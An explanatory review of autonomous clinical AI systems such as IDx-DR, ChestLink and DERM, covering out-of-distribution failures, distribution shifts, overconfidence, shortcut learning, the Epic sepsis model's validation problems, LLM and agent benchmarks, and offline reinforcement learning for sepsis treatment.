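# Out-of-distribution behaviour and autonomy creep in self-directed clinical AI systems

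## Medical AI that acts without a doctor deciding each case

Autonomous clinical AI is software whose output takes effect in a patient's care without a clinician approving that case first. Most medical AI only marks a shadow on a scan or estimates a risk, and a doctor decides what to do. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program that screens the eyes of people with diabetes and gives the result itself. A few other systems have since begun making similar decisions, such as signing off chest X-rays as normal and discharging people from urgent skin-cancer queues. Pilot programmes in Utah extend this to prescription renewals.

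These systems raise two safety problems. They may give wrong answers without warning for patients unlike those in their training data. Their independent role may also grow faster than the evidence or permission for it, which is called autonomy creep or scope creep.

### Training, and a patient outside it

The eye-screening program IDx-DR shows where the first problem comes from. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina and leaves tiny bulges, bleeding and fatty deposits that show up in photographs. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising all of these signs, so developers train a model by giving it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes separate detectors for the different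 kinds of damage, trained on more than a million small patches from retinal images of people with and without the disease. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one verdict. A model's training distribution is the range and mix of patients, equipment, records and outcomes in its training data.

The company then locked the software and tested it in 2017 at ten US primary care practices on people with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had usable results. A specialist reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of those 198. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%.

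A hypothetical 60-year-old man had laser treatment fifteen years ago, in another state, that left scars on his retina. His new clinic has no record of it, and he doesn't think to mention it. The trial excluded anyone with a history of retinal laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery, along with people who reported blurred vision or had once had a blocked retinal vein. The 87.2% was therefore measured on people without his history. His photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a case that differs enough from the training distribution that the model's tested accuracy may not apply to it. Some scarred retinas may have been among the million patches, and the software may assess his photograph correctly, but the trial doesn't show whether either is true.

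One algorithm checks his photograph for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. A sharp picture of a scarred retina can pass all these checks. The diagnostic algorithm then returns one of two results, more than mild retinopathy detected or not detected. It has no result for an unfamiliar kind of retina. The product's label excludes people with an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which would probably exclude him, but this only protects him if somebody at the clinic knows his history.

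### A ladder of independence

How much this matters depends on whether a clinician checks the software's output before it affects the patient. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the American Medical Association's billing classification, in force since January 2022. "Assistive" software detects something and leaves the analysis to the physician. "Augmentative" software also measures or analyses. "Autonomous" software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a clinician's involvement at the time. The scheme sorts systems by who interprets the data, but for safety it is more useful to sort them by what happens to the patient if no clinician does anything, which gives three levels.

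The least autonomous systems only give advice, and nothing happens unless a clinician acts. One example is ChestEye Quality, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes how the software compares a chest X-ray with the radiologist's written report and flags findings, such as a nodule or a rib fracture, that seem to be in the image but are missing from the report. A human judges whether the flag is right, and if everybody ignores it, the original report stands.

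At the middle level of autonomy, the system acts and a clinician can veto. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* gives the example of robotic systems for placing dental implants. The dentist approves a plan, and the robot guides or carries out bounded parts of the procedure along the approved path, with automatic safety stops. The dentist watches and can interrupt. According to the framework, the main danger at this level is that the supervising clinician fails to step in when an anomaly occurs.

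On the top rung of the ladder, the output takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. Frank and colleagues describe an equivalent level, where the device initiates diagnosis or management and a physician who disagrees must intervene. At their lowest level of "autonomous", the device only offers options that a physician must act on, which is still advice on this ladder. A product marketed as "autonomous" may therefore only give advice.

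### Three systems on the top rung

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and in under a minute the system recommends either seeing an eye specialist or retesting in 12 months. According to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* page, the product is for adults of 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and is used with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Under the FDA's 2018 decision, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease, including glaucoma, and physicians should review the result and advise the patient on referral. A doctor may well be present, but no doctor has to read the photographs, and many primary care doctors would not feel able to. More than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in the review *Artificial intelligence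 in retinal care*.

ChestLink, also from Oxipit, produces a final report only when it classes a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. One reason for this restriction, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, is that radiologists know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. ChestLink has a CE mark for autonomous use, which allows it to be sold in Europe for that purpose. The imaging company Sectra, which now owns it, offers it for adult X-rays under the name *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, with normal studies signed off "without a radiologist read".

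ChestLink's level of autonomy depends on the rules and workflow around it, so it can rise with no change to the software's code. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* reports that at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, a physician must validate each result before it reaches patients or referring doctors, which puts ChestLink at the lowest level of autonomy there. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* describes a large public clinic in Lithuania where ChestLink clears about 80% of the X-rays from occupational health checks and the examining doctor proceeds at once. Reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, but in practice the software's decision has taken effect before the signature matters.

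DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, sorts suspicious skin lesions. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens called a dermoscope. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with written results and advice on what to watch for. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. DERM is appealing because urgent cancer referrals make up about 60% of the 1.2 million yearly dermatology referrals in England and the wider UK, yet only 6% of them turn out to be cancer. These figures come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to use.

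NICE allows NHS teledermatology services to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, with regular monitoring of its performance. It makes an exception for people with black or brown skin, whose cases a healthcare professional must review, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. The small amount of data on patients with black or brown skin looks good, but NICE did not think it was enough.

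Accuracy figures for this kind of system depend partly on how common cancer is among the patients referred. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports that 99.5% of the lesions cleared by a system matching DERM's description were free of skin cancer. That is a strong result, but if 6% of referrals are cancer, a rule that cleared everyone would be right 94% of the time.

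All three systems are safer than the word "autonomous" implies because they act alone only on negative results. They refer patients with positive results to a human specialist, who can correct a false alarm, and send the rest home. No one is in a position to catch disease the systems miss, so unusual cases do harm when they are wrongly classed as negative.

### Why the two problems compound

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) was early to connect out-of-distribution errors with automation complacency. It warns that machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising a relevant change in context or data, and may go on making confident mistakes. It also warns that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine is usually right, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. In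 its example, a normally reliable system gets an input from outside its training data and confidently predicts a low risk of cancer instead of giving no answer. The busy clinician does not question the prediction and stops considering alternatives.

In that scenario, a clinician is still present but not checking closely. Challen and colleagues thought autonomous systems were a long way off in medicine, although the FDA had authorised IDx-DR nine months earlier. They were thinking mainly of systems that keep learning while in use. Removing the clinician altogether is the extreme case of their argument.

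A little arithmetic shows why "compound" is the right word. Suppose a system handles N cases, a share p of them are unfamiliar, the system gets a share e of those wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors. The number of errors from unfamiliar cases that reach patients is

N × p × e × (1 − c).

In an invented example, a system handles 10,000 cases, 1% of them unfamiliar. It gets 30% of the unfamiliar cases wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those errors, so 15 get through. Without the reviewer, all 30 get through. If the system's role also widens and triples the share of unfamiliar cases, 90 errors get through, compared with 45 if the reviewer had stayed. Because the two effects multiply, making both changes lets through six times as many errors as before.

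In the IDx-DR trial, human graders who read the whole image for diabetic retinopathy also noticed signs of other eye diseases. They noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people, and IDx-DR did not flag 6 of them. They noted small deposits or thinning associated with macular degeneration in 26, and IDx-DR did not flag 13. The software was never meant to find these signs. Abràmoff and colleagues stress that such small numbers are very uncertain, but estimate that about two people in the trial may have had some form of glaucoma and would have gone home without a referral.

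There is a decent case for letting the software act without a reviewer. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination. Reviewers also miss a great deal. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and found that it flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. And if Challen and colleagues are right about complacency, c was probably falling anyway as clinicians came to trust the machine. These arguments are strong for ordinary cases but weaker for the laser-scarred retina, because software can have an excellent average over familiar patients and still fail on the few who are different, for whom a doctor's knowledge of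 the history is most valuable.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous retinal readers gain speed and reach by giving up any continual feedback from clinicians. A doctor who overrules a program leaves a record of the disagreement that developers can study. But if nobody checks a patient the program has cleared, a missed case goes unnoticed until the disease shows itself, perhaps years later and at another clinic. The developer then has less evidence for deciding whether the system is ready for a larger role.

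Larger roles bring different cases. ChestLink clears about 80% of X-rays in the Lithuanian occupational checks, where most people are healthy. In the Danish hospitals, where the median age was 69 and 72% of the films were abnormal, it could correctly clear only 7.8% of all films. It would have cleared 120 films correctly and 10 abnormal ones wrongly, one of them critical, so about one in 13 of the films it cleared would have been abnormal. If the same 99.1% sensitivity held among 1,000 job applicants, 50 of them with abnormal films, and the software cleared 800, the figure would be about one in 1,800. A clinic that knew only the software's record on health checks would badly misjudge how the same software performs on a hospital ward.

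New equipment has a similar effect. A newer version of the retinal system uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a separate study of this version at eight US practices in 2023, funded by its maker. In June 2026 Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which makes its decisions from an ordinary smartphone picture, without a dermoscope or a hospital appointment. Skin Analytics (2026) presents these as the same autonomous decisions that DERM makes inside the NHS, where the company says it conducts one in nine urgent skin cancer assessments. DERM Zero has its own European clearance. But its pictures come from a different instrument, and its patients may not have had an urgent referral, so DERM's hospital record is not enough to establish how often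 DERM Zero will be right.

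## Why models fail on unfamiliar patients

DERM Zero's new camera and its new patients are separate changes, and a model can work well after one and still fail after the other. Three probabilities help distinguish such changes. Let x be the model's input, such as a photograph or a set of blood results, and y the truth about the patient, such as whether a mole is cancer. P(x) describes the mix of inputs, and P(y) describes how common each condition is. P(y|x), which a diagnostic model is trained to estimate, is the chance of a condition among patients whose inputs look like x. A distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the cases the model now receives, and it can involve a change in any of these probabilities.

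### The main kinds of shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The same test results still mean the same thing, but the model now gets combinations of results that it rarely or never saw in training. This would do no harm if the model had learned P(y|x) correctly for every possible patient, but it can only learn where it has examples. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that a model's performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from its training data. A child's chest X-ray is unfamiliar in this way to a model trained on adults, as is an adult's X-ray that shows an implant if the training images had none.

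Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in P(y). The disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in the people who have it, so P(x|y) stays fixed. ChestLink's move from occupational health checks to a hospital ward is partly a prevalence shift. P(y|x) changes as a result, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be disease where disease is common.

In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. Butler and colleagues point to the change in the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from signs of inflammation (Sepsis-2) to signs of failing organs (Sepsis-3). A patient with an infection, marked inflammation and healthy organs could count as a case under the old definition but not the new one. Medical progress can also cause concept shift. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) observe in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging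 infectious diseases* that a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there were vaccines would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. If vaccination isn't among the model's inputs, it will make the same prediction for identical records from 2020 and 2022, even though the risks differ.

An unseen disease is harder still, because the correct label is not among the model's possible answers. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, call this semantic shift. A program that could only answer "normal" or "bacterial pneumonia" would have had to give one of those labels to every early COVID-19 patient. Training a model later on records of those patients would have taught it the wrong label, because COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020 and hospitals entered the first cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.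 IDx-DR had a similar problem with patients who had possible glaucoma, a disease known to medicine but missing from the software's two results.

New equipment changes P(x|y), the way the same disease shows up in the data. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that works well at one hospital and badly at another. Investigators see that the input data differ, so they try the standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones. It barely helps. They later find that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, and that they should have recalibrated the measurements. Either explanation would produce similar statistics, so the investigators could tell which was true only by knowing how each hospital collected its data.

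Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts, in which several changes occur together, more common than not in healthcare, and DERM Zero is a fair example.

### When disease becomes more common

Prevalence shift can harm even patients who are not unusual. For example, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might clear patients on its own. At first, 2% of its patients have the disease, but the share rises to 20% when the clinic begins to accept referrals from elsewhere. The software, the camera and the look of the disease stay the same.

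| Per 1,000 patients | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 20 | 200 |
| With the disease, wrongly cleared | 2 | 20 |
| Without the disease | 980 | 800 |
| Without the disease, correctly cleared | 882 | 720 |
| Everyone cleared | 884 | 740 |
| Missed disease per 1,000 cleared | about 2 | about 27 |

Prevalence rises tenfold and the risk to a cleared patient rises twelvefold, since there are more sick people to miss and fewer healthy ones among the cleared. Bayes' rule gives the same result more directly. With p for prevalence, the chance that a cleared patient has the disease is

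p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

A negative result from this system divides the odds of disease by nine, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 441, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 36.

This is also the easiest shift to repair. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that developers who know the new prevalence can correct a model's probabilities with Bayes' rule instead of building a new model. A system that only answers yes or no needs a stricter cut-off instead. In the example, bringing the risk back to about 2 per 1,000 with specificity still at 90% would require a sensitivity of about 99.2%. Few systems could reach that without many more false alarms, so in practice this one would clear far fewer people.

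The need for a repair is hard to notice. Every image in the example is of a familiar kind, so checking images one at a time for strangeness would find nothing. Sensitivity and specificity, the two figures a manufacturer is most likely to quote, are also unchanged. Detecting the problem requires counting how many patients turn out to have the disease, which is hard when nobody checks the ones the system has cleared.

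### Why a model can be sure and wrong

One might hope that a model would at least be unsure about a patient unlike any it has seen. Often it isn't, and the reason lies partly in how it computes confidence. A typical classifier produces one score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the scores are s₁ to s_K, the confidence in answer k is

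e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

The model's percentages have to add up to 100 across the available answers, which leaves no share for "none of these". With two answers, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring one depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, a very common family, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit far from the data. ReLU is an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading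 away from the training data crosses from region to region, but because there are only finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two answers' scores change at exactly the same rate, one answer's score exceeds all the others by a growing margin, and the network's confidence in that answer approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues show that this happens in almost every direction.

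Suppose a model learned from blood tests with values between 1 and 10, and the gap between its scores for "disease" and "no disease" is the test value minus 5. At a value of 7, the model is 88% confident of disease, which may be about right. If a laboratory then switches units and sends a value of 60, the gap is 55 and the model's confidence is 100% to more than twenty decimal places. The training data included no patients with values near 60, so nothing in training kept the gap from growing that large.

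Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't solve this, because a gap between scores that grows without limit will still do so after division. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, in which each score fades with distance from the known examples, gives nearly equal probability to every answer when the input is far from those examples. So the problem comes from the type of network, not from classification itself.

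Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be infinitely far from the data. The model probably fails on the laser-scarred retina from the previous section for another reason. Before a network gives its scores, it reduces the image to a much shorter list of numbers, and training shapes that list to separate the answers the network has to choose between. A feature that never helped to separate them may be lost. A scarred retina and a healthy one can then end up with nearly the same numbers, so the model gives both about the same confidence. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), on software that picks medical terms out of clinical notes, cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues which found that this overlap causes more trouble than runaway scores.

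Text classifiers have the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes testing models on accounts of migraine and stomach complaints that fitted none of the six available categories. The uncertainty scale runs from 0 bits (complete certainty) to 2.58 bits (no preference among the six). The models' ordinary scores gave between 1.0 and 2.1 bits, so the models still favoured some categories even though all six were wrong. Computing the probabilities differently gave about 2.5 bits, which suggests that the models need not be this confident.

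A well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar patients. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) sets out the usual definition, under which a model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. That is an average over a group of patients. If 1 patient in 200 is unfamiliar, the model can be confidently wrong about every one of them while hardly changing the average.

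### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on a patient who would look ordinary to a doctor. Training favours any feature that predicts the labels in the training data, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

During the pandemic, many developers built COVID-19 datasets by pooling X-rays from several hospitals. Suppose 90% of the images from hospital A show COVID-19, but only 10% of those from hospital B do. Each hospital's images may also carry a trace of their origin, such as a watermark or a pixel pattern from a particular machine. A model that learns to recognise the hospital, and answers "COVID-19" for A and "no COVID-19" for B, is right 90% of the time without using the lungs at all. A watermark is also much easier to learn than a faint haze in the lower lungs. The model will score 90% again on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but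 its rule is useless at hospital C. Huang and colleagues describe this danger and identify both watermarks and imaging hardware as possible giveaways.

Other shortcuts come from the way staff care for patients. Very ill COVID-19 patients are usually X-rayed lying down, with the beam entering from the front, while healthier patients stand and the beam enters from behind. A model can therefore predict severity from the direction of the beam. Huang and colleagues also cite DeGrave's finding that COVID-19 models relied on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men, then used on older men scanned in ordinary, weaker scanners. The model could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

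Sometimes a model fails because its label is a poor measure of what it is meant to predict. In a case that Huang and colleagues retell, a model used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the model rated them as healthier than white patients who were just as sick.

A model that relies on shortcuts can fail on patients who would look ordinary to a doctor. The person at hospital C may have textbook pneumonia and an X-ray that a radiologist would find unremarkable. Which patients are unfamiliar depends on what the model learned to use, and its developers may not know what that was. Several of these shortcuts would have been obvious to a specialist, though, and Huang and colleagues think a medical imaging expert on the team might have foreseen the problem with beam direction.

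### The Epic sepsis model

One shortcut that models can easily learn from hospital records is to rely on what doctors have already done. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose record software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model is only advisory. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company tested it properly.

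Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They mainly measured the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's group found 0.63.

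At the hospital's cut-off, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Alerts are mainly meant for patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, who made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

Differences in Michigan's patients explain only part of the gap. Much of it was a concept shift, because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh argued that Epic had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Michigan used a definition closer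 to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition of sepsis.

A later study shows how much the model depended on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked at 77,582 stays at the same hospital and noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all signs that someone suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, using only scores from before the first order. Some of this drop may be because records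 contain less data early in a stay. Still, a model that depends on doctors' suspicion is particularly unsuited to working without a doctor, because it would lose its most useful input.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work on the new version had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out. The new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but its performance still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University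 of Michigan had to set its cut-off at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Depending on the site, only 13% to 26% of the patients above the cut-off had sepsis. The model was weakest at large referral centres with complicated patients, even though every site had first trained it on local records.

The new version's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and compared the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on the definition. Under Sepsis-3 it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most people in the study went home from the emergency department without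 being admitted, and they are comparatively easy to tell apart from septic patients.

According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Language models and altered exam questions

All of this assumes that somebody can find out what was in the training data. Epic could list its three health systems, but users of large language models do not know what the training sets contain, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, so they can't say which patients are out of distribution. A model that answers an exam question correctly may have worked out the answer, or the same question may have been in its training data. Researchers therefore take questions that models get right, change them in a way that shouldn't trouble someone who understands the medicine, and check whether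 the models still answer correctly.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and kept the 68 for which this was now the right choice. A model that reasons its way to the diagnosis should rule out the remaining options and pick the new one. All six models did worse on the changed questions. The two "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fell least, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three models fell by about 26 to 37 percentage points.

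Bedi and colleagues conclude that such systems should stay in supporting roles under human oversight until they can handle new situations. The evidence for that is suggestive but thin, because the test had only 68 questions, no doctors took the altered version, and all six models date from before the summer of 2025. The drop may also measure something narrower than poor reasoning, because language models seem to avoid answering "none of the above". *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, a 2026 test on images from inside the bladder, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that answer in only 9.5% to 27.3% of the cases where it was correct. OpenAI's o3 reached 45.5% without any worked examples. Even if this tendency explains the drop, it would still be a problem for patients with a disease the system has not seen, because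 a system that avoids "none of these" will give them a familiar diagnosis instead.

Newer models have done better in some respects. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max still recognised urgent cases about as well when researchers altered the wording. But contradictions led GPT-5 to abandon an initially correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases, while the other three models kept theirs. Emotional language also hurt GPT-5's performance, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern. A hospital therefore can't assume that one model's passing a test is good evidence about another, and that may include the next version of the same product.

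Real cases also unfold over time. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a study published in April 2026 that tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases. It took them through each case in stages, from the first list of possible diagnoses to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models were persistently weak at the first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. This is especially worrying for unfamiliar patients, because a doctor often has to keep their correct diagnosis on the list for a while without much evidence for it.

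### Agents, and what exams leave out

Agents are language models that plan a task and carry it out in several steps, such as searching a patient's record and then entering an order. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested 12 agents in a working record system on 100 long tasks drawn from real consultations, and found that they are still some way from handling such work reliably alone. *CHI-Bench* (2026) covers administrative tasks, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment, and gives agents a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks on the first try. When agents had to complete a task on all three tries, none scored above 20%. Faulty clinical reasoning accounted for 35.4% of the failures, unfinished work for 23.3% and broken policy rules for 13.2%. Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model, so the best score has probably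 risen.

*HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks, including one built on a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks that involved answering specific questions from patient records. It passed only four of the eight that involved finding whatever errors might be hidden in eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total, and no other agent did better on these. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense, because a specific question tells the agent what to look for, while with an unfamiliar patient it must notice for itself that something doesn't fit. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of the field, calls today's agents "competent perceivers yet immature operators".

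Most of these tests don't measure whether a model notices that something is wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) finds that they mainly score correct answers, successful execution and completion of predefined tasks. *MedUIGym* (2026) gathers 150,505 tasks from 17 sources, and for clinical actions it checks whether the requested order or note has appeared in the record. An agent that withheld an order because it seemed wrong for the patient would usually fail such a check. Exceptions include EHRSQL, a set of database questions that includes some the database can't answer.

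Better tests of this kind would still differ from seeing patients. The writer of an exam case has already selected the facts that matter. With the laser-scarred retina, the hard part is finding out that the patient had laser treatment, which a written question would mention. Diseases also appear in exams at different rates than in a clinic, so a score of 95% can't be converted into a number of missed diseases per 1,000 cleared patients. That calculation requires the prevalence at that clinic and the error rate on its patients. Most exams also count every mistake equally, whether it would lead to a second appointment or to the patient's death.

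Altered questions are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A model that fails when one option changes clearly isn't ready to decide alone. Passing shows only that it can handle that change, and patients differ in ways that no question-writer has thought of. The trial at Mass General Brigham came closer to real clinical use. The sepsis model scored every patient for almost six months without clinicians seeing the results, and Dutta and colleagues afterwards compared the scores with the patients' outcomes.

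## Treatment systems that choose actions doctors rarely took

A diagnostic model encounters unfamiliar cases only when its inputs change, for example because of a new kind of patient or a new camera. A system that chooses treatments can also create unfamiliar cases by giving an ordinary patient a dose that doctors almost never gave to similar patients. Its training data may include many patients with dangerously low blood pressure and many on no drugs, but hardly any in both groups. The system then has almost no evidence about how its choice will affect the patient.

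### Learning from recorded treatment

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the eventual results of a series of decisions, normally by trial and error. Trying random doses on intensive-care patients would be unethical, so medical researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which works only from records of what doctors did.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical set-up for sepsis. It uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, with each stay divided into four-hour blocks. Each block has a state (a summary of the patient's measurements), an action and a reward. An action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so there are 25 possible actions. The reward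 is zero until the final block, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

The aim is to find a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state. A common method called Q-learning estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward after action a in state s. It goes through the records again and again, moving each estimate towards

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

In this equation, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's state four hours later, and "max" takes the highest value among all the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. The final block has no later state, so Q is the average reward. When the estimates settle, the policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

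The trouble comes from taking the maximum. In this invented example, 503 very ill patients are in the same state in their final block:

| Vasopressor dose | Patients | Survivors | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 220 | +10 |
| Medium | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Low | 3 | 3 | +100 |

The low dose looks far better than the others because all three patients who received it survived. Even if its true survival rate were 30%, all three would survive about 3% of the time, and a system with 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 state-action combinations where this kind of chance result can occur. The three patients may also have been healthier than their records show, which could be why their doctors chose a low dose.

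The error then spreads to earlier decisions. With γ at 0.99, an action that lets patients deteriorate into this state gets a value of 99, although nearly half the patients in that state died. An action after which 90% of patients survive would get only about 79.

Gottesman and colleagues saw something like this in real data. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the usual treatments get low values, while there are almost no records of minimal treatment failing. A neural network will produce a value even for an action with no records at all, and there are no patient outcomes to correct that value.

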